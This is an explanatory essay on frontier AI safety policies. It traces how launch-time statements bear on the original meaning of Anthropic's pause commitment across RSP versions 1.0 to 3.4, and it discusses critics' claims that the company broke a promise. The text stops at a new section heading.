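# Launch-time explanations as evidence of what AI safety policies originally meant

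## Safety policies and the explanations published with them

In a frontier AI safety policy, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that now have similar policies. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but Anthropic (2026) notes that governments in California, New York and the EU have started to require such documents.

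A company rarely publishes a safety policy without explaining it. It writes an announcement, its executives give speeches, its staff answer questions, and some of what they say is plainer or firmer than the policy itself. Years later, when the company applies, narrows or replaces the policy, people go back to those statements to check what it promised. It helps to distinguish three kinds of source. The formal text is the published policy document, in a stated version with an effective date. A launch explanation is a statement about what the policy means that the company or its staff made when they introduced it or soon after. A later explanation is one they made after a dispute had begun or the rule had become burdensome.

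### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic describes the principle behind its original policy as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". In 2023 nobody could say when a model would become able to help build a weapon, and it made little sense to impose the precautions for such a model on much less capable ones. So the company specifies in advance the ability that would call for precautions (the capability threshold) and what those precautions are (the required safeguards). It also states what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, which is usually to hold back the release or stop training.

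The rule on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies if a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novice could have found anyway. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model does not escape the rule because another company's chatbot already gives the same help. If the rule applies, OpenAI must secure the model to a set standard, and its safeguards against misuse must also meet a set standard before anyone outside OpenAI can use the model.

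If OpenAI's testers find that a new model has crossed this threshold, which the company labels "High", a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI releases the model if the safeguards are good enough. Otherwise it withholds the model but may keep developing it under the tighter security. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards fit for that level. A model would cross that threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

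The rule is orderly, but some of its terms still require judgement. OpenAI defines "novice" in the rule but gives no measure there of how much help is "meaningful", so two honest testers could disagree about the same results.

The tests also have to come early enough. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in method) and also every three months. It intended the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and its effective compute grows almost fourfold before the next. Anthropic would still catch the model before the danger point, with a factor of about 1.5 to spare. This assumes that someone can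 measure the buffer, which turned out to be difficult.

If a test was triggered and Anthropic had the next level's protections ready, it would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and revise the policy before resuming. If the danger really was close, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next level and built its protections. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them.

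Some policies also have an escape clause, a provision that lets the company relax its rules in stated circumstances. In 2025, OpenAI added one under which it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

### The two policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is named after "scaling", which means making models more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. The policy's first two generations were based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which tied a level of capability to required security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version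 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from 8 July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI scored each model twice in every area of risk, without safeguards and with them, and the score with safeguards determined whether it could release the model or develop it further. Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025, along with a company post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a further rewrite was under way. On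 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged its newest model by the framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

### Who explains a policy, and to whom

The most official launch explanation is the company post. Anthropic (2023) published one on the day the RSP took effect, with a short summary of each safety level. A chief executive may also explain the policy in person, as Amodei (2023) did in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, six weeks after the RSP's release. Drafters, the people who wrote the policy or led the writing, can explain it too. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP and, as Williams and Freund note, set out the reasoning behind it in a detailed blog post.

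Other staff also explain the policies, some more closely tied to the text than others. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, described the company's approach to catastrophic risk to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. This is a borderline case because the framework came out twelve days later. Finally, some explanations come from outside co-authors and advisers. ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave what Anthropic called "substantial advice and collaboration" on the first RSP. A week after that policy appeared, ARC Evals published its own post on responsible scaling policies in general, and OpenAI linked to it in the beta framework.

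Where an explanation appears also matters. A company post has probably gone through several rounds of review, while an employee's reply in an online discussion may have gone through none. Some explanations reach the public second-hand. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), for example, quoted OpenAI's announcement the day it came out.

The explanations also vary with their audience. In its launch post, Anthropic addressed a paragraph to the business side, assuring it that the RSP would not disrupt the availability of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which responded to the British government's interest in such policies, singled out the company's pause commitment, under which it would stop scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models.

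### Amendment, clarification, reinterpretation and breach

A hypothetical company has this rule: "Before we release a new model, outside experts will test it for thirty days." A year later, a model is running late and a competitor is about to launch.

The company could amend the rule by publishing a new version on 1 June that replaces thirty days with fourteen, announcing the change, and applying the shorter period from then on. It would not be making any claim about what the old rule meant.

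An explanation could clarify the rule. For example, the text might not say whether weekends count towards the thirty days, and the company, when asked, might answer that they do.

A company could reinterpret a rule in its safety policy without changing the wording. For example, it could start saying that "outside experts" always meant experts from outside the team that built the model, so that its own employees in another department qualify.

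The company could instead breach the rule by releasing the model after nine days of testing while the rule still requires thirty. This is a breach whether the company admits it, keeps quiet or hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's public log of changes contains real examples of an amendment, a clarification and a breach. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders; until then it had explicitly excluded only insiders whom a state had compromised. In April 2026, it clarified a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress, because readers had pointed out that the phrase could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In October 2024, it reported a few instances in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy, including a small breach in which it finished a round of evaluations three days late.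 Some critics also allege that the pause commitment has been reinterpreted, and Williams and Freund record a debate over how strong that commitment ever was.

Real cases can be harder to classify than the invented ones. After the late evaluations, Anthropic clarified how it counted the interval and also lengthened it from three months to six, so the same revision contained a clarification and an amendment. Another item on the same list doesn't clearly fit either category. Anthropic had replaced some of its tests for autonomous behaviour without revising the policy, and conceded that an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a revision. Whether it broke its rule depends on what the passage meant. People can also dispute whether a change counts as an amendment, since an amendment has to be made openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers in 2025 that the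 company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because, as Goldman and Kahn reported, the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use).

The hardest distinction to draw is between clarification and reinterpretation, because in both cases the company leaves the rule's text unchanged and tells people what it means. Only evidence of the earlier meaning can separate them, and a launch explanation can provide it. If the imaginary company had told reporters at launch that nobody on its payroll would do the testing, its later account of "outside" would be a dishonest reinterpretation. If it had said at launch that a separate department would run the tests, the later account would repeat what it had already said, and at worst the company would have chosen its words badly.

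### Why the original meaning matters after an amendment

Questions about what a safety policy originally meant can remain even after the policy has been openly amended by the proper procedure and the old rule no longer applies.

One reason is that an amendment applies only from its date onward. The imaginary company might release a model in March after thirty days of testing by its own employees, then amend the rule in June to allow this. The amendment wouldn't cover the March release, so whether the company kept its word would depend on what "outside experts" meant in March.

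The other reason concerns the change itself. A company can follow its amendment procedure exactly and still betray people's trust if it had led them to expect that the rule would hold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented its policy as fixed. Anthropic required board approval for any update, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. In the launch post Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess", and OpenAI called its beta a "living document". Merely revising the policies therefore broke no promise. But Anthropic also wrote in version 1.0 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a modest change to the tests, and a reader could fairly take that as a guide to the kind of change to expect. Readers also need to know what the rule meant beforehand to judge how large a change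 is, since dropping a firm promise is a bigger step than dropping one that was always conditional.

The original meaning of a policy matters more when someone has relied on it, which means acting on a promise in a way that leaves them worse off if it is not kept. An engineer might turn down another job because she believed the company would stop when its rules required it. If the company then changes the rule openly, she has fair notice of the new rule but cannot get the other job back. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether she understood the old rule correctly, and she may well have learned about it from the announcement or an interview without reading the policy.

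Three views differ on how much a launch explanation should count against a policy's formal text, and on whether the company may later disown it. On the first, the explanation binds along with the document, because people accepted the policy as the company described it. On the second, only the text binds, because it is what the company formally adopted. On the third, the authors' purpose has authority, and the company may revise its rules when they stop serving that purpose. These views can lead to different conclusions about a policy that requires thirty days of testing by "outside experts". If the company said at launch that no employee would take part, the first view rules employees out. On the second, the answer depends only on what "outside experts" means in the document. On the third, it depends on what the testing was for. If the aim was an independent check, thirty days of testing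 by the company's own staff might be unacceptable, while ten days by a better team of outsiders might be enough.

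## What Anthropic said about pausing in 2023, and how its policy changed

The main dispute about launch explanations concerns Anthropic's pause commitment. In 2026 critics accused the company of breaking a promise to stop. Assessing that charge requires knowing what Anthropic wrote, what its staff and advisers added, and when the wording changed.

### Version 1.0 on pausing

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The commitment appears in bold type on the second page.

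Two pages after the sentence with "implies", in a list of initial commitments, the company made the same point directly: "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the containment measures in place. So pausing seems to have been a promise, even though the word "implies" on its own might suggest that the company was only drawing a consequence from its levels.

Read with the rest of the document, "and/or" seems to mean that the required response depended on which safety measures were missing, not on which response Anthropic preferred. Each safety level had containment measures, which Anthropic needed before it could train or store a model, and deployment measures, which it needed before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. At ASL-3, containment mostly meant having security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely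 to succeed in stealing the weights, and states could not steal them without significant expense. For deployment, world-class experts had to attack the model's safeguards and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. If Anthropic's security was good enough but its misuse filters were not, it could continue training but had to hold back the release. If its security was inadequate, it had to stop training.

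Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4, and the warning signs for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. If tests showed that a model had reached ASL-3 before Anthropic had done this, the company could not continue training, however good its security was.

Anthropic called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. During a pause, its partners would keep the models they already had. Anthropic set no maximum length for a pause, and it warned that meeting the higher levels might require research or technical breakthroughs.

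### Rivals, emergencies and amendments

In version 1.0, Anthropic assigned a model to a level based on how much danger it added to a baseline of search engines, textbooks and similar sources. The baseline could change, so if defences against biological attack improved, or dangerous information became easier to find, a model that had once needed ASL-3 protections might later need only ASL-2. But in a footnote, Anthropic ruled out adjusting the baseline for other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it wrote that the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

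Under the footnote, Anthropic could not lower a model's level because a rival had released a similar one. If a rival's model could already guide a novice through making a pathogen, a second such model from Anthropic might add little to the world's total danger, but its level would stay the same. The footnote was about how to classify a model, and Anthropic did not say there how long it would hold a pause while others raced ahead. But the duty to pause depended on the classification, so a rival's release could not end the pause either.

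Anthropic made a narrow exception for extreme emergencies. It applied only if a "clearly bad actor" (Anthropic's example was a rogue state) was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and if AI itself would be useful in the defence. Anthropic then "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards does not obviously fit this description. If Anthropic had meant to keep going whenever a competitor did, it is hard to see why it would have needed such a specific exception.

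The amendment procedure gave Anthropic a much broader way to avoid a pause. Apart from getting the required board approvals, Anthropic only had to record an update in the document before acting on it. It did not bar itself from weakening the policy, even during a pause, so it could in principle have changed the rule and resumed training without breaking any procedural commitment. Anthropic said most updates would be incremental, which was the closest it came to limiting what an amendment could do, but it worded this as an expectation.

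### The announcement and its first readers

In the launch post, published the same day, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The word "implicitly" matches "implies" in the policy, but "temporarily" is new. It is accurate because a pause would end once the protections were ready, but a reader might take it to mean a short pause, which version 1.0 did not guarantee. The sentence covers only training, though elsewhere the post described a commitment not to release ASL-3 models if expert testing showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

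The company then argued that the rule would give it a strong incentive to solve certain safety problems, since it could not scale until it had, and that it could use its most capable permitted models to help. It compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. This explanation is softer in tone than the bold sentence, but the condition for pausing is the same.

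Some early readers had expected a firmer commitment to stop. In an online discussion of the launch post, one praised Anthropic for committing to pause training if a model failed its tests, then edited the comment to add that the pause would last only until the ASL-3 containment measures were in place. Another complained of shifting goalposts, having understood that Anthropic would go no further once a model could copy itself, and now finding that the company planned to keep building past that point with better protection.

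In the same discussion, someone asked what would happen if a released model turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had believed, after businesses had come to depend on it. An Anthropic employee replied that the company would try very hard to avoid this, partly because withdrawing a model would be so unpleasant. Apart from giving that motive, the employee kept to the policy's text, quoting a passage under which Anthropic would stop supplying new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and, in a safety emergency, add the minimum safeguards needed to continue the service responsibly.

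A week after the launch, ARC Evals, now called METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an introduction to such policies. It recommended that developers make further scaling depend on concrete tests. If the tests were accurate enough, METR expected this approach to "halt AI development" wherever a dangerous ability appeared and to let work continue where none had. "Halt" is a stronger word than "pause", but METR was describing a type of policy and could not commit Anthropic to anything, although it had advised the company on its RSP.

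METR also said it hoped to win over both people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted measures like a moratorium, and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups had a reason to support the idea, since development would stop only if the danger turned out to be real. As a result, people endorsed the same policy with very different expectations of how often a company would stop.

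### Two kinds of pause

"Pause" already had another meaning in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That pause would have applied to every developer, whatever its tests showed, while Anthropic's would apply only to Anthropic, and only if its safeguards fell behind.

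Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed a general pause on the Logan Bartlett podcast on 6 October 2023, while explaining the RSP. He described two extremes, building everything as fast as possible and stopping, either indefinitely or for a set period. He had some sympathy for the people who wanted to stop, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". This is compatible with version 1.0 as long as one distinguishes the two kinds of pause. It still affects what the public could have understood, because a listener who knew the policy only from the interview would have heard its chief advocate argue against pausing. Amodei's view of a general pause has been stable. In November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), though he wanted it to slow down and added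 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Evan Hubinger connected the two meanings later that October in his post *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He disclosed at the top that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft the RSP. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and that it makes sense to write that condition into a responsible scaling policy. People with no such condition in mind, he argued, want a stop, which he thought was not yet realistic. He did not expect companies to manage alone, and wanted governments to adopt similar policies with the strongest possible conditions.

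Several readers objected to the title because "done right" suggested that other proposals for a pause were wrong or inferior. Hubinger replied that he did not think pauses were bad or that RSPs were enough. He claimed that "getting good RSPs is an effective way to implement a pause".

That goes further than anything in version 1.0, and it came from someone who had worked on the document. But when a reader raised shortcomings in Anthropic's own policy, Hubinger said he would mostly not comment on it because he wanted to keep the discussion on RSPs in general. He also acknowledged a large gap in his plan. Researchers could already test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but they could not yet reliably test whether it would try. His account of how things might go well assumed that someone would solve this problem. If a policy required such a test at some future level,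 a pause at that level would last until the test existed.

### Early warnings

A commenter on Hubinger's post warned of a "motte-and-bailey", in which people advance an ambitious claim but retreat to a modest, easily defended one when challenged. The ambitious claim here would be that RSPs make scaling safe, and the modest one that they are a useful first step. The commenter feared that policymakers might remember only the ambitious claim. The commenter accepted that writing a good policy was an unsolved problem, but objected to how its supporters had described their attempt.

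The same commenter listed what a good policy would need, including "some way of handling race dynamics", because otherwise a careless rival could ignore the policy, or publish a weaker one and carry on. So within weeks of the RSP's publication, people were already discussing the difficulty that Anthropic later gave as its reason for rewriting it.

Not everyone over-read the policy. Another participant in the Hubinger discussion said that, from the wording of the launch post and the RSP alone, they would have seen such policies as "an excuse to continue scaling while being respectably cautious". A third thought it dangerous to assume that a pause would be temporary, since developers might reach a point where no adequate protection was available. Both were responding to the expectation of continued progress that Anthropic had built into the policy and its announcement, and neither expected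 the company to be eager to stop.

*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a critical commentary, questions whether a developer's scaling is responsible if it induces someone else to scale irresponsibly. Anthropic had ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, but it had not promised to consider how its own progress affected their behaviour. A company could therefore follow version 1.0 perfectly and still speed up the race.

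### What Anthropic told governments

Anthropic made its firmest statement to the British government. In its response on responsible capability scaling, it repeated the bold sentence about pausing almost word for word, dropping "implies", and introduced it as "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". It also said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. A government official reading this would reasonably have concluded that the pause commitment was central.

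In the same document, Anthropic described the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". The word "unilaterally" has attracted attention because of what the company wrote about unilateral commitments in 2026. In 2023 it referred to adopting the policy, which Anthropic did without waiting for others to adopt one. The footnote on rivals is more direct evidence of whether the company would also carry out a pause while others kept going.

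At the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, Amodei began by explaining that the RSP arose because AI risk is hard to measure when the technology moves so quickly. He said that a few years earlier AI systems could barely put together a coherent sentence, and now they could pass medical exams. These opening remarks gave a reason for having such a policy but did not change its terms.

| Date | Speaker and capacity | On pausing | Compared with version 1.0 |
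|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, in its launch post | The system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training | Softer in tone, same condition |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, adviser on the RSP, writing about such policies in general | Development halts where tests find dangerous capabilities | Firmer, but binds no company |
| 6 October 2023 | Amodei, chief executive, on a podcast | A general pause makes little sense | Concerns a different kind of pause |
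| October 2023 | Hubinger, employee and drafter, in his own post | RSPs are an effective way to implement a pause | Goes further, but not about Anthropic's policy in particular |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic, in its response to the British government | The pause commitment is perhaps the RSP's most notable aspect | Repeats it and gives it more prominence |

### Version 2.0 and the clause on competitors

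Anthropic opened version 2.0, in October 2024, by stating that in the 2023 policy it had publicly committed itself "not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This is a plain prohibition, firmer than the launch post because it omits the words "implicitly" and "temporarily". It is also unusual evidence, since it explains version 1.0 but is part of the formal text of version 2.0. Anthropic kept the sentence in version 2.2, in May 2025, so it remained at the start of the policy until the 2026 rewrite.

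Further into version 2.0, however, Anthropic added an escape clause. It covered cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk, and so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

This reverses the footnote in version 1.0. Anthropic had used the pathogen example to rule out the argument that a second dangerous model adds little risk, but version 2.0 gave that argument as a possible reason for relaxing Anthropic's own protections. The clause could change the pause commitment without mentioning pausing. Anthropic had to pause when a model lacked the safeguards its capabilities required, and it could now avoid a pause by lowering the requirement. The clause said only that Anthropic "might" do this, and it required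 a serious risk to the world, which is more than ordinary commercial pressure. But it no longer required the actor to be a rogue state or the catastrophe to be imminent.

Anthropic did not draw attention to the change. The change log it still publishes with the policy lists what the company calls the most notable changes in version 2.0, and the clause on competitors is not among them. The entry begins by assuring readers that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the opening of version 2.0 and the list of changes would have believed that the 2023 commitment was intact.

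The log does describe other changes that affected when a pause might begin. Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help counted as ASL-3, and Anthropic had to stop training if the protections for that level were not ready. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in that version, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In version 2.1 it dropped the promise to define each new level before training models at the level below, so a missing definition could no longer stop a training run. But version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research,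 which gave the company another possible reason to require stronger safeguards.

Around the end of 2024, a commentator discussing the launch post argued that Anthropic had presented its RSP in a way that was misleading in practice, at least to people working on AI safety. The commentator thought the sentence about a temporary pause might be technically true, but that the policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to stop and wait for sufficient safeguards. The commentator added that employees often used similar language, and that many had perhaps not considered what would really happen. The complaint, made more than a year before Anthropic removed the general commitment, was about candour. The commentator did not want Anthropic to pause regardless of what other developers did, and thought the caution many employees expected would be imprudent.

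At the start of 2025, a reader made a related criticism of *RSPs are pauses done right*, saying that Hubinger had used one term for both voluntary company policies and rules that governments might impose. The reader thought the title could be roughly right if governments imposed such policies across the industry. But the reader thought it was wrong about voluntary policies, because companies were unlikely to choose to stay paused until they reached a reasonable level of safety, and that Hubinger should have made this clear.

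### Version 3.0 and the policy now in force

In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic divided its safeguards into two columns. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the second, more demanding set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

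Anthropic presented this as a change. It wrote that the previous RSP had committed it to bringing the risk from its models down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That describes version 1.0 well. It fits version 2.0 less well, because the clause on competitors had already allowed Anthropic to take other developers into account. Even so, Anthropic was formally acknowledging that its earlier commitment had not depended on rivals. The outside analysts Williams and Freund read the first version in the same way, summarising it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has since denied that RSPs were ever meant as promises to pause regardless of what others were doing.

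The company's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped and others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic noted that this had not yet happened.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but that it was worried about the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also said that tests were giving ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.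 It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic promises there to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
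- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers the case people usually have in mind. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and two rivals are close behind, one careful and one careless. Under version 1.0 Anthropic would have had to pause unless the careless rival met the test for an extreme emergency. Under version 2.0 it would have had to either pause or invoke the clause on competitors and lower its requirements. Under version 3.0 it may continue, because it is not clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. But if its case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that others already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve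 its risk report, which must compare its protections with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

Anthropic has since revised the wording on pausing once, in version 3.1, in April 2026. Readers had found the original unclear, and Anthropic explained that under version 3.1, as under 3.0, it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the RSP did not require it. In version 3.4, the current version, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases outside the listed scenarios. This signals willingness to pause but creates no duty to do so, since Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the commitment.

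The definition of "highly capable" has changed too, which changes when Anthropic would have to delay. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model can qualify if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Dramatic acceleration roughly means that progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

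Doubling the pace of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because it means fitting two years of growth into one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026 the company also said that if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace constant, this would not count as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would then not have to delay under either of the two commitments, unless the models could also replace its research staff.

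Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a first move towards the legislation he was proposing.

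## The view that launch explanations are part of the promise

Critics of version 3.0 said that Anthropic had broken a promise, though they did not generally deny that it had the power to amend its policy. They held that a promise is whatever a speaker knowingly leads others to expect, and that the written policy was only one source of people's expectations. Anthropic's staff had also been explaining the policy since 2023, in online discussions, at events and in private. On this view, if those explanations led people to expect that the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind, then stopping was part of the promise, and the amendment procedure does not settle whether Anthropic kept it.

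### What the critics say they heard

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, gave the most detailed testimony in a comment on Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which the leader of the rewrite defended it. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him before they sailed past the Sirens. They said this when he pressed them about a different promise, not to push forward the state of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had made and then broken. By his account, the employees contrasted any vague promise of that kind with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment, and told him he should hold the company to its thresholds. If he remembers this correctly, they were deliberately distinguishing commitments from impressions and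 counted the RSP as a commitment.

Habryka also recalled conversations about security. Employees told him that Anthropic aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He replied that no company could achieve this and that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. He wrote that many of them told him he must be bad at thinking about cybersecurity. In 2023, Hubinger publicly told another doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the criticism was lazy. These rebuffs matter to the argument because an employee who tells a sceptic that his doubts are foolish is vouching for the policy, not just describing it and leaving the listener to decide how far to trust it.

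Replying to the same post, the commenter aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. According to aysja, employees had strongly defended that structure, and many people had relied on it, including when making career decisions. For these reasons, aysja called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise".

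Ruben Bloom wrote that in 2022, employees justifying their work at Anthropic told him he should worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Later the company offered the RSP as reassurance, and now, he wrote, "that too has caved". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Bloom and similarly argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He says this made it harder for anyone to trust its next promise, including other AI companies and governments that might want to coordinate with it.

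Habryka and Mowshowitz claim that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to answer for having made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. Their claim does not imply that Anthropic should now pause because of what it wrote in 2023.

People who favour the new policy confirm the critics' account of the general impression, so it is not seriously in dispute. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to think the RSP committed Anthropic to pausing unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, went further in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that much of the text of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented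 "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He thought this showed poor judgement and counted himself among those at fault. People still disagree about whether an impression of this kind amounts to a promise.

### The privacy-policy analogy

Hubinger thought that Habryka had misused his 2023 comments. Hubinger had been replying to someone who said the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, and he maintained that the text was perfectly clear on that point. He had not been addressing the claim that Anthropic might change the text.

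Habryka responded with an invented case about his own forum. A user complains that LessWrong's privacy policy doesn't help him estimate the chance that his private messages will be sent to third parties. Habryka replies that the policy clearly commits the forum never to send them, and that the user evidently hasn't read it. A week later, Habryka invokes sub-entry 58, which lets him change the policy at any time, and sends all the user's messages to third parties. The user protests that Habryka had said he was committed to never doing this. Habryka answers that they had only been discussing what the policy said, not how it might change, and that the earlier conversation is irrelevant because the policy no longer says that.

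The last answer is absurd, and it has the same form as Hubinger's defence. The user asked about the policy only to find out what would happen to his messages. Habryka pointed out that the person Hubinger was answering had also used the word "actually", when asking when Anthropic would actually pause. Another participant agreed with Habryka that nobody should use "commit" to mean "commit unless we change our mind", especially when answering a question like that.

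The analogy works well against Hubinger's defence, but it matches what Anthropic did less closely. The forum applies its new rule, without warning, to messages that the user sent under the old one. Anthropic announced its change in advance and applied it to future decisions. A closer parallel would be a forum that announces that it may share messages sent from next month onwards. Most users would then have much less to complain about, because they could stop writing. The exceptions would be people who had already done something irreversible because of the old rule, such as moving all their correspondence to the forum. The strength of the complaint against Anthropic therefore depends partly on whether anyone had relied on its old policy in this way.

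### Assurance without the word "promise"

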